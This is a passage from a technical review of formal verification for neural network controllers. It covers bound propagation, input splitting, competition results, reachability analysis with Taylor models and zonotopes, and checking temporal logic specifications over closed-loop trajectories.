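Suppose the program must check whether the example controller's next state, 0.5x plus the spike term, is at most 1.2 for every x in [0, 1]. It uses linear bounds with the best α, tests the midpoint of each box and splits boxes in half. At each of the first ten splits, it can discard one half immediately. The table shows some of the boxes that remain.

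| Splits | Remaining box | Upper bound on the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | 479.9 |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | 161.5 |
| 3 | [0.5, 0.625] | 39.1 |
| 5 | [0.59375, 0.625] | 11.4 |
| 7 | [0.59375, 0.60156] | 1.75 |
| 9 | [0.59961, 0.60156] | 1.41 |
| 10 | [0.60059, 0.60156] | 1.3005 |

The last bound is exact, since the state 0.601 leads to 1.3005. The midpoint of the last box, about 0.60107, leads to 1.226, which refutes the claim. To find the whole violating strip, a designer can let the program continue and also set aside boxes whose lower bound is above 1.2. After 20 splits, each remaining box is less than a millionth wide, and the only two undecided boxes contain the ends of the strip, at about 0.60090 and 0.60110.

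To prove the claim between 0.602 and 1, the same search needs about 1,630 boxes with intervals, compared with four with linear bounds. With intervals, it has to keep halving the boxes until 2000w is small enough.

Splitting the input works well for controllers with few state variables, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on the sign of an undecided unit instead. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to extra multipliers that bring the chosen signs into the linear bounds, so the verifier does not have to solve a linear program for each split.

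How the problem is split also affects completeness. Splitting on the units' signs must end, because a network has finitely many units and is linear once all their signs are fixed. Splitting the input may never end when a claim holds with no margin. For example, the next state never exceeds 1.3005, but interval bounds can't prove this with boxes of any size, because the bound for the box containing 0.601 is always slightly higher.

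The 2026 results on ACAS Xu, a benchmark of 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, show how much splitting contributes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs. Of the 186 properties, 139 hold and 47 don't. The table lists some of the tools and how many of the 139 each proved within the limit of 116 seconds per property.

| Tool | Method | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | linear bounds without splitting | 54 |
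| Agate | intervals with splitting | 85 |
| NNV | star sets, from loose to exact | 130 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splitting | 137 |
| PyRAT | zonotopes with splitting | 139 |
| nnenum | star sets at several levels of precision | 139 |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds with splitting | 139 |

On these networks, loose bounds with splitting proved more than tight bounds without it. The tools also differ in implementation and hardware, so the table is not a pure comparison of methods.

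### Worst-case complexity

Sasaki and colleagues point out that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Verifying here means deciding whether some input in a box produces an output that satisfies given linear inequalities, such as those that describe a violation. The problem is in NP because a "yes" answer is easy to check. Given the right pattern of on and off ReLUs, one linear program confirms that a suitable input exists.

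It is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP, because a network can encode 3-SAT. That problem asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". One ReLU unit represents this clause:

r(x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

If the inputs are 0 or 1, the unit outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of all clause units, so it reaches 1 only if every clause is true. Its second output is the sum of r(x) − r(2x − 1) over all variables, where each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The formula is satisfiable exactly when some input in the box makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A fast verifier for all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which most computer scientists believe no algorithm can do.

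NP-completeness is a worst-case result, so it does not show how hard a typical trained controller is to verify. The exponential running time of exact methods comes from undecided units, and a small box may leave few of them. The same function can be easy or hard to verify depending on how the network represents it. For example, the competition's Relusplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same outputs with more undecided units.

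Measured verification times also vary widely. When researchers first verified the ACAS Xu properties, some took seconds, others took days, and a few never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 within the time limit. Another benchmark applies the 3-SAT encoding to 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every one. In tests for a third benchmark, α,β-CROWN left about 5% of 60,000 image classifier properties undecided after 1,000 seconds each. For one of the six classifiers, it left 14% undecided.

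### Network sizes in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The networks in the annual competition range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) observed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools have converged on linear bounds with branch-and-bound, running on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. In the main track of 2026, it solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%), where an instance is one property of one network. The runner-up was Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant.

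| Benchmark in 2026 | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
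| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Four tools solved at least 15 of the 18 instances for the largest network, VGGNet16, which has 138 million parameters, but only two proved anything in the drone benchmark, whose network has 275. One reason is the size of the input set. An image property covers small changes to a single picture, and some VGGNet16 properties allow only one pixel to change, whereas controller properties often cover a large part of the state space. Verifiers can therefore handle networks as large as VGGNet16 only for certain properties.

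A high score also doesn't prove that a tool is sound, because the organisers penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer instances, but the benchmark's designers had already removed the instances for which a standard attack found a counterexample. SobolBox got full marks on two benchmarks, although it infers its bounds from samples and its developer describes its "verified" answers as unsound.

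### Why these results don't carry over to closed loops

Controllers in the closed-loop competition are much smaller. The cruise control network has fewer than 2,000 parameters, and the model car's controller has one hidden layer of 500 units. Sasaki and colleagues still describe reasoning about networks inside control systems as a key challenge.

Even the exact range of commands can be too little information to bound the next state tightly. For example, over states in [0, 1], the commands of the linear controller u = −0.5x without the spike range exactly from −0.5 to 0. A program that uses only these two ranges must allow for every pairing of state and command, so it places the next state x + u between −0.5 and 1. The true range is 0 to 0.5, a third as wide.

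A closed loop also uses the controller repeatedly, for 50 control periods in the cruise control specification. The set computed for one period is the starting set for the next, so any overestimate carries over, and larger sets leave more ReLU units undecided. Treating the loop as one long network does not avoid this, because 50 copies of the controller contain about 5,000 ReLU units in about 250 consecutive layers. The plant lies between the copies, and its equations of motion are usually nonlinear.

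The form of the bounds therefore matters as much as their width. Linear relaxation gives the command as a function of the state, here −0.5x, so the program can simplify x − 0.5x to 0.5x and recover the exact range. CROWN-Reach, the closed-loop extension of α,β-CROWN, uses these linear bounds to analyze the plant.

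## Computing every state the closed loop can reach

The reachable set at a given time is the set of states that the closed loop can be in at that time, starting from the initial set. With these sets for the whole horizon, a verifier could check many specifications directly. In the cruise control benchmark, for instance, the follower keeps a safe distance if no reachable set contains a state with too small a gap. Verifiers can rarely compute reachable sets exactly, so they compute over-approximations, which contain the true sets but may be larger.

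### One control period

Most tools work forward in time and repeat the same steps in every control period:

1. Start with a set R that contains every state the closed loop can be in at the start of the period.
2. Compute a set U that contains every command the network can produce from R, using the methods of the previous section.
3. Compute a set that contains the plant's state at every moment of the period, for every starting state in R and every command in U. The command stays constant during the period.
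4. Compare this set with the specification.
5. Compute a tighter set for the end of the period, simplify its description if necessary, and use it as R for the next period.

The comparison in step 4 depends on the task. Proving that the closed loop avoids a region requires that no computed set overlaps it. Proving that the loop stays in a region requires that every set lies inside it. Proving that the loop reaches a region requires only that the whole set lies inside it at one moment.

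This procedure is sound by induction. The first R is the initial set, so it contains every possible initial state. If R contains every possible state at the start of one period, steps 2 to 5 produce a new R that contains every possible state at the start of the next. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) uses this argument for a method that returns either "PROVEN" or "UNKNOWN".

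Their method simplifies step 3 by replacing the plant's continuous motion with a standard simulation formula that jumps from one control step to the next, so its proofs apply only to that formula. To cover the continuous plant, an engineer would have to add a bound on the formula's error at each step and a set containing every state the plant can reach between steps. Existing software for validated simulation can compute both.

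### Enclosing the plant's motion

Many tools represent the plant's motion with Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an error interval, and their sum is guaranteed to contain the true value.

For example, suppose a plant follows dx/dt = −x for a period of 0.1, starting anywhere in [0, 1]. The tool first computes a rough set that no trajectory leaves during the period. It starts with the candidate [−0.2, 1.1]. If x stayed in this set, its rate of change −x would be between −1.1 and 0.2, so x would change by between −0.11 and 0.02 over the period and remain within [−0.11, 1.02]. Since this interval lies inside the candidate, a standard theorem on differential equations (the basis of Picard iteration) guarantees that every trajectory stays in [−0.11, 1.02] for the whole period.

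The tool then expands the solution in powers of time:

x(0.1) = x(0)·(1 − 0.1 + 0.1²/2) + error = 0.905·x(0) + error

The error is −x(s)·0.1³/6 for some time s in the period. Because x(s) lies in [−0.11, 1.02], the error is between −0.00017 and 0.00002. The result is a Taylor model with the polynomial 0.905·x(0) and this error interval.

Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the rules for calculating with Taylor models. To add two of them, a program adds the polynomials and the error intervals. To multiply (p₁, I₁) by (p₂, I₂), it multiplies the polynomials and takes the new error interval as

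Int(p₁)·I₂ + Int(p₂)·I₁ + I₁·I₂

where Int(p) is an interval that contains all values of p. The controllers in that paper run an optimisation at every step instead of a neural network, but the treatment of the plant is the same. The polynomials keep the initial state as their variable throughout the analysis, so the set for step 50 is still a function of where the trajectory started.

In the closed-loop competition, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant. CROWN-Reach combines them with linear bounds on the network, and JuliaReach combines them with zonotopes.

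### Why errors compound

The program in the previous section used only the ranges of the state and the command. It placed the next state between −0.5 and 1, although the true range was 0 to 0.5. Repeating this calculation makes the estimated range less accurate at every step. The table uses the linear controller u = −0.5x and the initial set [0, 1].

| Step | True reachable set | Set computed from separate ranges |
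|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| 1 | [0, 0.5] | [−0.5, 1] |
| 2 | [0, 0.25] | [−1, 1.25] |
| 3 | [0, 0.125] | [−1.625, 1.75] |
| 4 | [0, 0.0625] | [−2.5, 2.563] |
| 5 | [0, 0.03125] | [−3.782, 3.813] |

At every step, the true set halves but the computed set grows by a factor of 1.5. At step 2 the computed set already exceeds the limit of 1.2, so the verifier has to return "unknown". Over 50 control periods, as in the cruise control benchmark, growth at this rate would multiply the width by more than 600 million.

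Keeping the command as a function of the state avoids this, as shown in the previous section. Zonotopes preserve this dependence by writing the state and the command in terms of a shared variable ε. With ε between −1 and 1, the state is 0.5 + 0.5ε and the command is −0.25 − 0.25ε, so the next state is 0.25 + 0.25ε.

The verifier also needs to track how errors in the network's output carry over between steps. Suppose the output is within 0.01 of −0.5x. After one step, the state is 0.25 + 0.25ε with an error of ±0.01. In the next step, this error appears in the state and, multiplied by −0.5, in the command, and the network adds a new error of ±0.01. If the verifier stores errors as plain intervals, it has to add the sizes of all three contributions, which gives 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.01 = 0.025. After five steps the error is ±0.13 and still growing. If each error has its own variable, the first two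 contributions partly cancel, so the total is 0.015 after two steps and never exceeds 0.02.

The list of variables grows with every step, and so does the computing time. Tools therefore occasionally merge small terms, which loses the relations between them. Le and colleagues use another remedy, shrink wrapping. When a Taylor model's error interval becomes large, the program enlarges the polynomial part to cover the error, so that later steps can track the error through the polynomial.

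*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes* (Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri, 2023) bases its method on such shared variables. Its symbolic zonotopes preserve linear relations between the network and the plant over many steps, and an extension does the same for polynomial relations.

Polynomial relations matter because reachable sets are often curved. An ordinary zonotope is always convex, so it has to fill in the space inside a curve. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, in which variables can appear as powers and products. In Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022), in *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, the program replaces each neuron with a quadratic function and adds a bound on the error. For a ReLU unit whose input z lies between −1 and 1, one choice is

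(z + 1)²/4 − 0.25 ≤ r(z) ≤ (z + 1)²/4

The two curves are 0.25 apart, whereas the parallel lines of an ordinary zonotope are 0.5 apart.

Exact methods for ReLU networks have a different problem in a closed loop, because the number of sets can grow in every control period. Kochdumper and colleagues write that early tools had to unite these sets into one convex set or box to keep the number manageable. This often added a large over-approximation, which removed much of the benefit of the exact calculation.

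Xie and Alanwar point out that a Taylor expansion is most accurate at one point, but verification requires accuracy over a whole set. The Taylor series of the sigmoid function around 0, for example, converges only for inputs between −π and π. On a wider range, adding more terms makes the approximation worse. They replace Taylor polynomials with Chebyshev polynomials, which fit a function over a whole interval. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev enclosure is 1.3 times as wide.

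In some of the closed loops tested, this change alone turned the verification result from "UNKNOWN" to "PROVEN". The change makes no difference when the system is itself polynomial, because then neither method has to approximate anything. In 280 paired runs on two such systems, the results were bit-for-bit identical.

### What splitting costs

As with a network alone, a verifier can tighten its bounds by splitting the initial set into pieces and analysing each one separately.

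Splitting can even compensate for the lost relation between state and command in the table above. With 19 equal pieces, every computed set stays below 1.2 and falls below 0.2 by step 4, so the verifier can prove the specification. But splitting only reduces the starting width, and the width still grows by a factor of 1.5 per step. If x had to stay below 1.2 for 20 steps instead of 5, the verifier would need about 1,400 pieces.

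The number of pieces also grows exponentially with the number of uncertain coordinates. If each coordinate had to be split into 19 parts, two coordinates would produce 361 pieces, four would produce 130,321 and six would produce about 47 million.

The quadrotor benchmark in the 2026 competition has six uncertain initial coordinates (three positions and three velocities), each between −0.4 and 0.4. JuliaReach could prove the specification only for ranges one hundredth as wide, which took about 10 seconds. Covering the whole initial set would take 100⁶, or a trillion, boxes of that size and, at 10 seconds per box, about 300,000 years of computing.

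CROWN-Reach needed only 1,024 pieces for the same initial set. It divided each position range into eight parts and one velocity range into two, and left the other two velocities whole. An engineer can save a lot of time by finding which coordinates cause the loose bounds and splitting only those. The pieces are independent, so the tool can also analyse them in parallel.

### A proof by hand

The example controller violates its specification mainly because its spike can push the state from 0.601 up to 1.3005. Suppose the designer reduces the factor in front of the spike from 1000 to 200:

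u = −0.5x + 200·[r(x − 0.600) − 2r(x − 0.601) + r(x − 0.602)]

The spike is now only 0.2 high, and the specification is still "always x ≤ 1.2 and eventually x ≤ 0.2, within steps 0 to 5". If we split the initial set [0, 1] at the three points where a ReLU unit switches, every unit is either active or inactive throughout each piece, so the next state x + u is a linear function of x on that piece.

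| State x | Next state | Range of the next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.600 | 0.5x | 0 to 0.3 |
| 0.600 to 0.601 | 200.5x − 120 | 0.3 to 0.5005 |
| 0.601 to 0.602 | 120.4 − 199.5x | 0.301 to 0.5005 |
| 0.602 to 1 | 0.5x | 0.301 to 0.5 |

The reachable set at step 1 is therefore [0, 0.5005]. All of these states are below 0.600, where the spike has no effect, so the state halves at every later step. The sets at steps 2 and 3 are [0, 0.2503] and [0, 0.1252], with upper bounds rounded up.

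The largest value in any of the sets is 1, at step 0, so x never exceeds 1.2. At step 3, every state is below 0.2. Both parts of the formula therefore hold for every initial state in [0, 1], which proves the universal claim. By step 5 the state is at most 0.0313, so every trajectory has a robustness of at least 0.1687.

Computing every reachable state covers the violations that are almost impossible to find by sampling. The original controller has two resting points inside the spike, where the state never moves. The smaller spike has none, because every state in it moves to 0.5005 or less in one step.

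The split was essential to this proof because a verifier that applied the linear bounds of the previous section to [0, 1] as a single piece could only show that the next state is at most about 96, so it would have to return "unknown". With the original factor of 1000, the same table gives a range up to 1.3005 at step 1, which is a real violation because the ranges in the table are exact.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

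The closed-loop competition tests these methods on more realistic systems. In 2026, four tools (CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) describes the previous edition, which used the same benchmarks and included a fifth tool, NNV. Sasaki and colleagues found that outcomes for the four returning tools were essentially unchanged in 2026. The main improvement was in speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor model libraries, which cut its time for one double pendulum controller from 40 to 14 minutes.

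The table gives times in seconds for selected benchmarks, with the number of pieces in brackets where Sasaki and colleagues report a split. It omits immrax, which treats the controller as if it acted continuously.

| Benchmark | Uncertain coordinates | Control periods | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 4 | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Model car | 4 | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 (21) |
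| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Cart on a spring, ReLU controller | 4 | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 66 (240) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 20 | unknown | 67 (225) | 825 (72) |
| Quadrotor | 6 | 50 | 33 | 3,466 (1,024) | unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unknown | no result | unknown |

No tool is best on every benchmark. CORA verified the quadrotor about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, but it couldn't verify the double pendulum, which the other two tools could. An "unknown" from one tool is therefore a good reason to try another before changing the controller.

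The number of uncertain coordinates doesn't explain which benchmarks are hard. Attitude control has as many as the quadrotor, but all three tools verified it within 8 seconds. One difference is the size of the initial set. In the attitude benchmark each coordinate varies by only 0.01, compared with 0.8 for the quadrotor. (For attitude control, the results table lists immrax as having found a violation, but the accompanying text describes a proof, so that result is unreliable.)

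The number of control periods matters too. In a benchmark where the network balances a pole on a cart, it acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 periods. Only CORA obtained a proof, and only for a smaller set of initial states. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the frequent control steps make the computed sets too large.

Spacecraft docking remains unsolved, even though its plant is linear and the simulations look safe. A small spacecraft approaches a larger one and has to obey a speed limit that becomes stricter as the distance d shrinks:

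speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054·d

Sasaki and colleagues blame this nonlinear specification. That can't be the only reason, because the set CORA computes grows out of control over time, and CORA doesn't use the speed limit to compute it.

The initial set makes the task even harder. Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28. At the nearest corner, the distance is about 99.0 and the speed limit is 0.403. The highest initial speed is 0.396, so the initial margin there is only 0.007. Unless the controller slows the spacecraft quickly, a slight overestimate of its speed in the first few periods is enough to prevent a proof.

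In a collision avoidance benchmark, the difficulty is instead the number of ways the pilot can respond. The system has nine networks and gives the pilot one of nine pieces of advice every second, such as "do not climb". The pilot can often choose among three accelerations that follow the advice, and the specification has to hold for every choice. Over ten seconds, there are up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of choices.

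The tools checked only one or two fixed strategies. The pilot always chooses the middle acceleration in the first, and the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together in the second. For an initial climb rate of −22.5, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety under the first strategy but found a violation under the second, so a proof for the middle acceleration doesn't establish the specification. For a climb rate of −19.5, the two tools proved safety under both strategies, but those proofs don't cover a pilot who switches between them.

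### Working backwards from the goal

Computed sets tend to be largest at the end of the horizon, when a reach task requires them to be small. A verifier can shorten the forward analysis by working backwards from the goal for the last few steps.

In the hand proof, the target is x ≤ 0.2. Each step halves every state in [0, 0.6], so any state in this set is at most 0.15 two steps later. The forward analysis gives [0, 0.5005] after one step. This interval lies inside [0, 0.6], so every trajectory reaches the target by step 3, and the verifier does not need to compute the forward sets for steps 2 and 3.

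Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, apply this idea to nonlinear plants with ReLU controllers in discrete time. FABRIC runs F steps forward from the initial set and B steps backward from the goal or the unsafe region. The two kinds of task need different backward sets:

- For a reach task, the backward set may contain only states that are certain to reach the goal, whatever the disturbance. The computed set has to be an under-approximation, which may leave out some suitable states but must not include any unsuitable ones. The proof succeeds if the forward set at step F lies entirely inside it.
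- For an avoid task, the backward set must contain every state that could enter the unsafe region under some disturbance, so the computed set has to be an over-approximation. The proof succeeds if the forward set at step F doesn't overlap this set for any number of remaining steps, and no earlier forward set overlaps the unsafe region.

A short companion paper, *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026), outlines the same strategy without results. It defines the backward set for both reach and avoid tasks as the states that are certain to enter the target. This definition is too narrow for avoid tasks because it leaves out states that enter the unsafe region under only some disturbances. The FABRIC paper corrects this by defining the two sets separately.

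To over-approximate a backward set, FABRIC encodes the network and the plant as a mixed-integer problem and computes a box from the lowest and highest values of each coordinate among states that can reach the target. The first box is loose because the calculation covers the system's whole operating domain. FABRIC then uses that box as the domain and repeats the calculation until the box hardly shrinks. For attitude control, the final box had less than 1/2,900 of the volume of the one an earlier method found, and it took less time to compute.

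Under-approximations are harder to compute. The most successful of three methods draws sample states from the over-approximation, keeps those that reach the target and fits the largest possible box inside their convex hull. The samples don't guarantee that the states between them also reach the target, so the program runs a forward analysis from the box and accepts the box only if the resulting set lies entirely inside the target.

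The program also has to preserve relations across steps, because reducing the set to a box after every step makes errors compound, as in the earlier table. FABRIC can instead encode several consecutive steps as one optimisation problem, which preserves these relations but takes longer to solve.

Akinwande and colleagues compared FABRIC with a purely forward method from the same group. The table shows the times in seconds for the largest network in each test.

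| System | Forward only, both tasks | FABRIC, reach task | FABRIC, avoid task | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart on a spring | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Model car | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude control | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

For the car, FABRIC took about a quarter of the time, although only 3 of the 50 steps ran backward. This suggests that the last forward steps took by far the longest to compute. For the other two systems, FABRIC took longer in total because the backward calculation took more time than it saved. For attitude control, it was faster only when the engineer needed to prove just the avoid task.

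These times aren't comparable with those from the competition, because Akinwande and colleagues trained their own controllers and changed the goals and some of the horizons. They had to choose F and B by hand and leave automating this choice to future work.

An avoid proof also requires the forward set at step F, and every trajectory from there on, to lie inside the operating domain, because the program searches for dangerous states only there. For the car, the paper lists a domain with speeds from −1 to 1, but the initial speeds are about 1.5. This may be a misprint, but an engineer using the method should check it.

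The specifications in this section are simple compared with those in papers on training. In the competition, the closed loop has to reach a region, avoid one, stay in one, or do some combination of these. Training papers often report satisfaction rates for nested formulas that require, for example, visiting several places in order and staying at one for a given time. A sequence of reachable sets is often not enough to check such a formula, because different trajectories may complete each part at different times and the sets don't show which states belong to the same trajectory.

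## Checking a full temporal logic formula over all trajectories

Suppose a robot on a line follows x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k), starts anywhere in [0, 2], and must be in the goal region [3, 4.5] at some step from 0 to 4. The controller always commands u = 1. Every trajectory satisfies the specification, because a robot that moves 1 unit per step can't jump over a region 1.5 units wide. The lowest robustness is 0.25, for example from x(0) = 0.25, where the robot is at 3.25 at step 3 and 4.25 at step 4. But no reachable set lies inside the goal, because the reachable set at step k is [k, k+2], which is 2 units wide.

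Another controller can produce the same reachable sets and still violate the specification. It also commands u = 1, except at step 2, where it commands u = 7 − 2x. That step moves the robot from x to 7 − x, which maps [2, 4] onto [3, 5] in reverse order. A robot that starts at 0 passes through 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6, and misses the goal.

| Step | Reachable set for both controllers | Initial states in the goal, constant controller | Initial states in the goal, reversing controller |
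|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | [0, 2] | none | none |
| 1 | [1, 3] | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | [2, 4] | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 3 | [3, 5] | [0, 1.5] | [0.5, 2] |
| 4 | [4, 6] | [0, 0.5] | [1.5, 2] |
| Any step | | [0, 2] | [0.5, 2] |

The reachable sets in the table are exact, so tighter bounds would not help. A sound verifier that uses only these sets must return "unknown" for both controllers.

### Keeping the link to the initial state

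Splitting the initial set solves the problem for the constant controller. A robot starting in [0, 1] is in [3, 4] at step 3, and one starting in [1, 2] is in [3, 4] at step 2. This interval lies inside the goal, so two pieces are enough for a proof. For the reversing controller, the piece [0, 0.25] leads to sets that never touch the goal, which proves a violation. As before, the computation needed for splitting grows quickly with the number of uncertain coordinates.

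Reachset temporal logic is an established way to evaluate a formula on reachable sets. A program rewrites the STL formula as a combination of tests that each check whether every state in one reachable set satisfies a predicate. *Formal synthesis of closed-form sampled-data controllers for nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2020) combines this logic with reachable sets computed by CORA and requires every time bound in the formula to be a multiple of a fixed step.

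The robot's specification would still fail such a test, because the test covers a whole set. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kochdumper and Bak, 2023) shows a system that the tests reject although all its trajectories satisfy the formula. It attributes the rejection to spurious traces, which are sequences of states that fit the reachable sets but that the system can't produce. For the constant controller, the sequence 0, 1, 2, 5, 6 is a spurious trace.

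Their remedy is to record which initial states lead to which reachable states. The reachability program has to supply a function that gives the state at each time in terms of the initial state and the disturbances, with a guaranteed error bound. For the constant controller, this function is x(0) + k. The verifier can then work out the last two columns of the table directly:

1. For each predicate and each time, find the part of the initial set from which the predicate holds.
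2. For "and" and "always", take the intersection of the parts. For "or" and "eventually", take their union.
3. If the result for the whole formula is the entire initial set, the specification holds.

The error bound makes each part smaller. If the state is only known to within e, the robot is certain to be in the goal at step k when x(0) lies between 3 − k + e and 4.5 − k − e. Consecutive parts still overlap or touch as long as e is at most 0.25, which is also the lowest robustness. A specification that holds with a larger margin can therefore be proved with looser bounds.

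Kochdumper and Bak's verifier automatically refines the time step and its other settings until it finds a proof or a violating trajectory. Kochdumper and Bak guarantee that it finishes for every decidable problem. It can also return the part of the initial set that satisfies the formula, which for the reversing controller would be [0.5, 2]. The implementation covers only linear systems without a neural network, but they state that the concept extends to nonlinear systems. The method needs the state expressed as a polynomial in the initial state plus an error interval, which the Taylor models of the previous section provide.

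### Refining only the sets that matter

Some "unknown" results come from coarse time steps rather than lost relations. Suppose a vehicle starts at x = 0, moves at 1 metre per second, and must reach x ≥ 2.2 within 2.5 seconds. With one-second time steps, the program computes a single set of positions, [2, 3], for the period from 2 to 3 seconds. Part of this set lies below 2.2, so the result is "unknown". With quarter-second steps, the set for the period from 2.25 to 2.5 seconds is [2.25, 2.5], which lies entirely above 2.2 and so proves the claim.

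Using small steps everywhere would waste computing time, so Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto (2025), in *Uncertainty Removal in Verification of Nonlinear Systems against Signal Temporal Logic*, refine only the sets that leave the formula undecided. Their program gives each predicate one of three values at each time: true if the whole reachable set satisfies it, false if no state in the set does, and undetermined otherwise. When the program combines these values, "true or undetermined" is true and "false and undetermined" is false, so many undetermined values don't affect the final answer.

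Each remaining undetermined value has a marker identifying the reachable set it came from. The program recomputes the marked sets more precisely and evaluates the formula again. If a value is undetermined only because the simulation has not covered the full horizon, the program extends the simulation instead. The method handles nested formulas and the "until" operator. Besset and colleagues report that it removed much of the uncertainty in a case study on a nonlinear oscillator.

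This kind of refinement would not help with the robot, because its sets are already exact. The goal predicate is undetermined at steps 1 to 4, and a disjunction of undetermined values is also undetermined. An engineer who gets this result should therefore also try splitting the initial set.

### Turning the formula into a neural network

Hashemi and colleagues, in their 2023 paper, avoid reachable sets of states altogether and bound the robustness directly. They write the robustness rules as a ReLU network, using the identity

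min(x, y) = ½·[r(x + y) − r(−x − y) − r(x − y) − r(y − x)]

The first two terms add up to x + y, and the last two subtract the absolute difference between x and y. For 0.2 and 0.16875, the two parts of the first worked example, this gives ½·(0.36875 − 0.03125) = 0.16875. Changing the last two minus signs to plus signs gives the maximum.

The operators "always" and "eventually" require a minimum and a maximum, respectively, over many time steps. The program compares the values in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on, so a window of 51 steps needs six rounds. The depth of the formula network therefore grows logarithmically with the trajectory's length and linearly with the size of the formula.

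A second network computes the trajectory, with one block for each time step. Each block copies all earlier states and adds the next one. The formula network then receives the complete trajectory. It computes "eventually" as a maximum over the steps of one trajectory, so different trajectories can reach the goal at different times. For the robot with the constant controller, the exact output range would start at 0.25, which would prove the specification.

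Hashemi and colleagues bounded the output of this combined network with both exact and approximate star sets. The table shows results for three specifications, one of them with two plants.

| Specification | Steps | Star sets | Robustness range | Time (s) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-avoid, two state variables | 100 | exact | 0.0150 to 0.0161 | 1,167 | verified |
| | | approximate | −0.0319 to 0.0256 | 35 | unknown |
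| Reach-avoid, three state variables | 50 | exact | 0.00576 to 0.00581 | 1,903 | verified |
| | | approximate | −0.0308 to 0.0136 | 43 | unknown |
| Cruise control, learned plant | 53 | exact | 15.9 to 38.5 | 260 | verified |
| | | approximate | 11.7 to 41.7 | 24 | verified |
| Cruise control, linear plant | 53 | exact | 17.1 to 39.0 | 139 | verified |
| | | approximate | 17.1 to 39.0 | 5.5 | verified |

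For the first specification, the approximate range is about 50 times as wide as the exact one and includes negative values. For cruise control, the margin is large enough that the approximate method is sufficient. It therefore makes sense to try the approximate method first and use the exact one only if the answer is "unknown".

Except in the linear case, each plant in the table is a ReLU network that Hashemi and colleagues trained on simulated data, so the proofs apply to that network and not directly to the original equations. This matters most for the second specification, where the lowest robustness is below 0.006.

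Another set of tests uses an artificial plant and requires the system to visit several regions in order. The formula for four regions is

eventually[5,8] (P₁ and eventually[6,11] (P₂ and eventually[6,7] (P₃ and eventually[8,9] P₄)))

Each time window starts when the system visits the previous region, so a list of reachable sets would not be enough to check this formula.

| Regions to visit | Last time window | Robustness range | Time (s) | Answer |
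|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | [20, 24] | 0.1033 to 0.2000 | 78 | verified |
| 3 | [12, 16] | 0.1033 to 0.1735 | 1,955 | verified |
| 4 | [8, 9] | 0.1032 to 0.1462 | 2,369 | verified |
| 4 | [9, 10] | −0.3271 to 0.1040 | 1,023 | falsified |

Moving the last window by a single step changes the answer from "verified" to "falsified". The range is exact, so the negative values belong to real trajectories of the model. The upper end is still positive, so some initial states satisfy the new formula. In the tests, computing time depended on the formula as well as on the controller and the plant. Verification with three regions took 25 times as long as with two, although the horizon grew only from 32 to 35 steps. This is probably because the extra minimum and maximum operations add ReLU units, where the exact method may have to split its sets.

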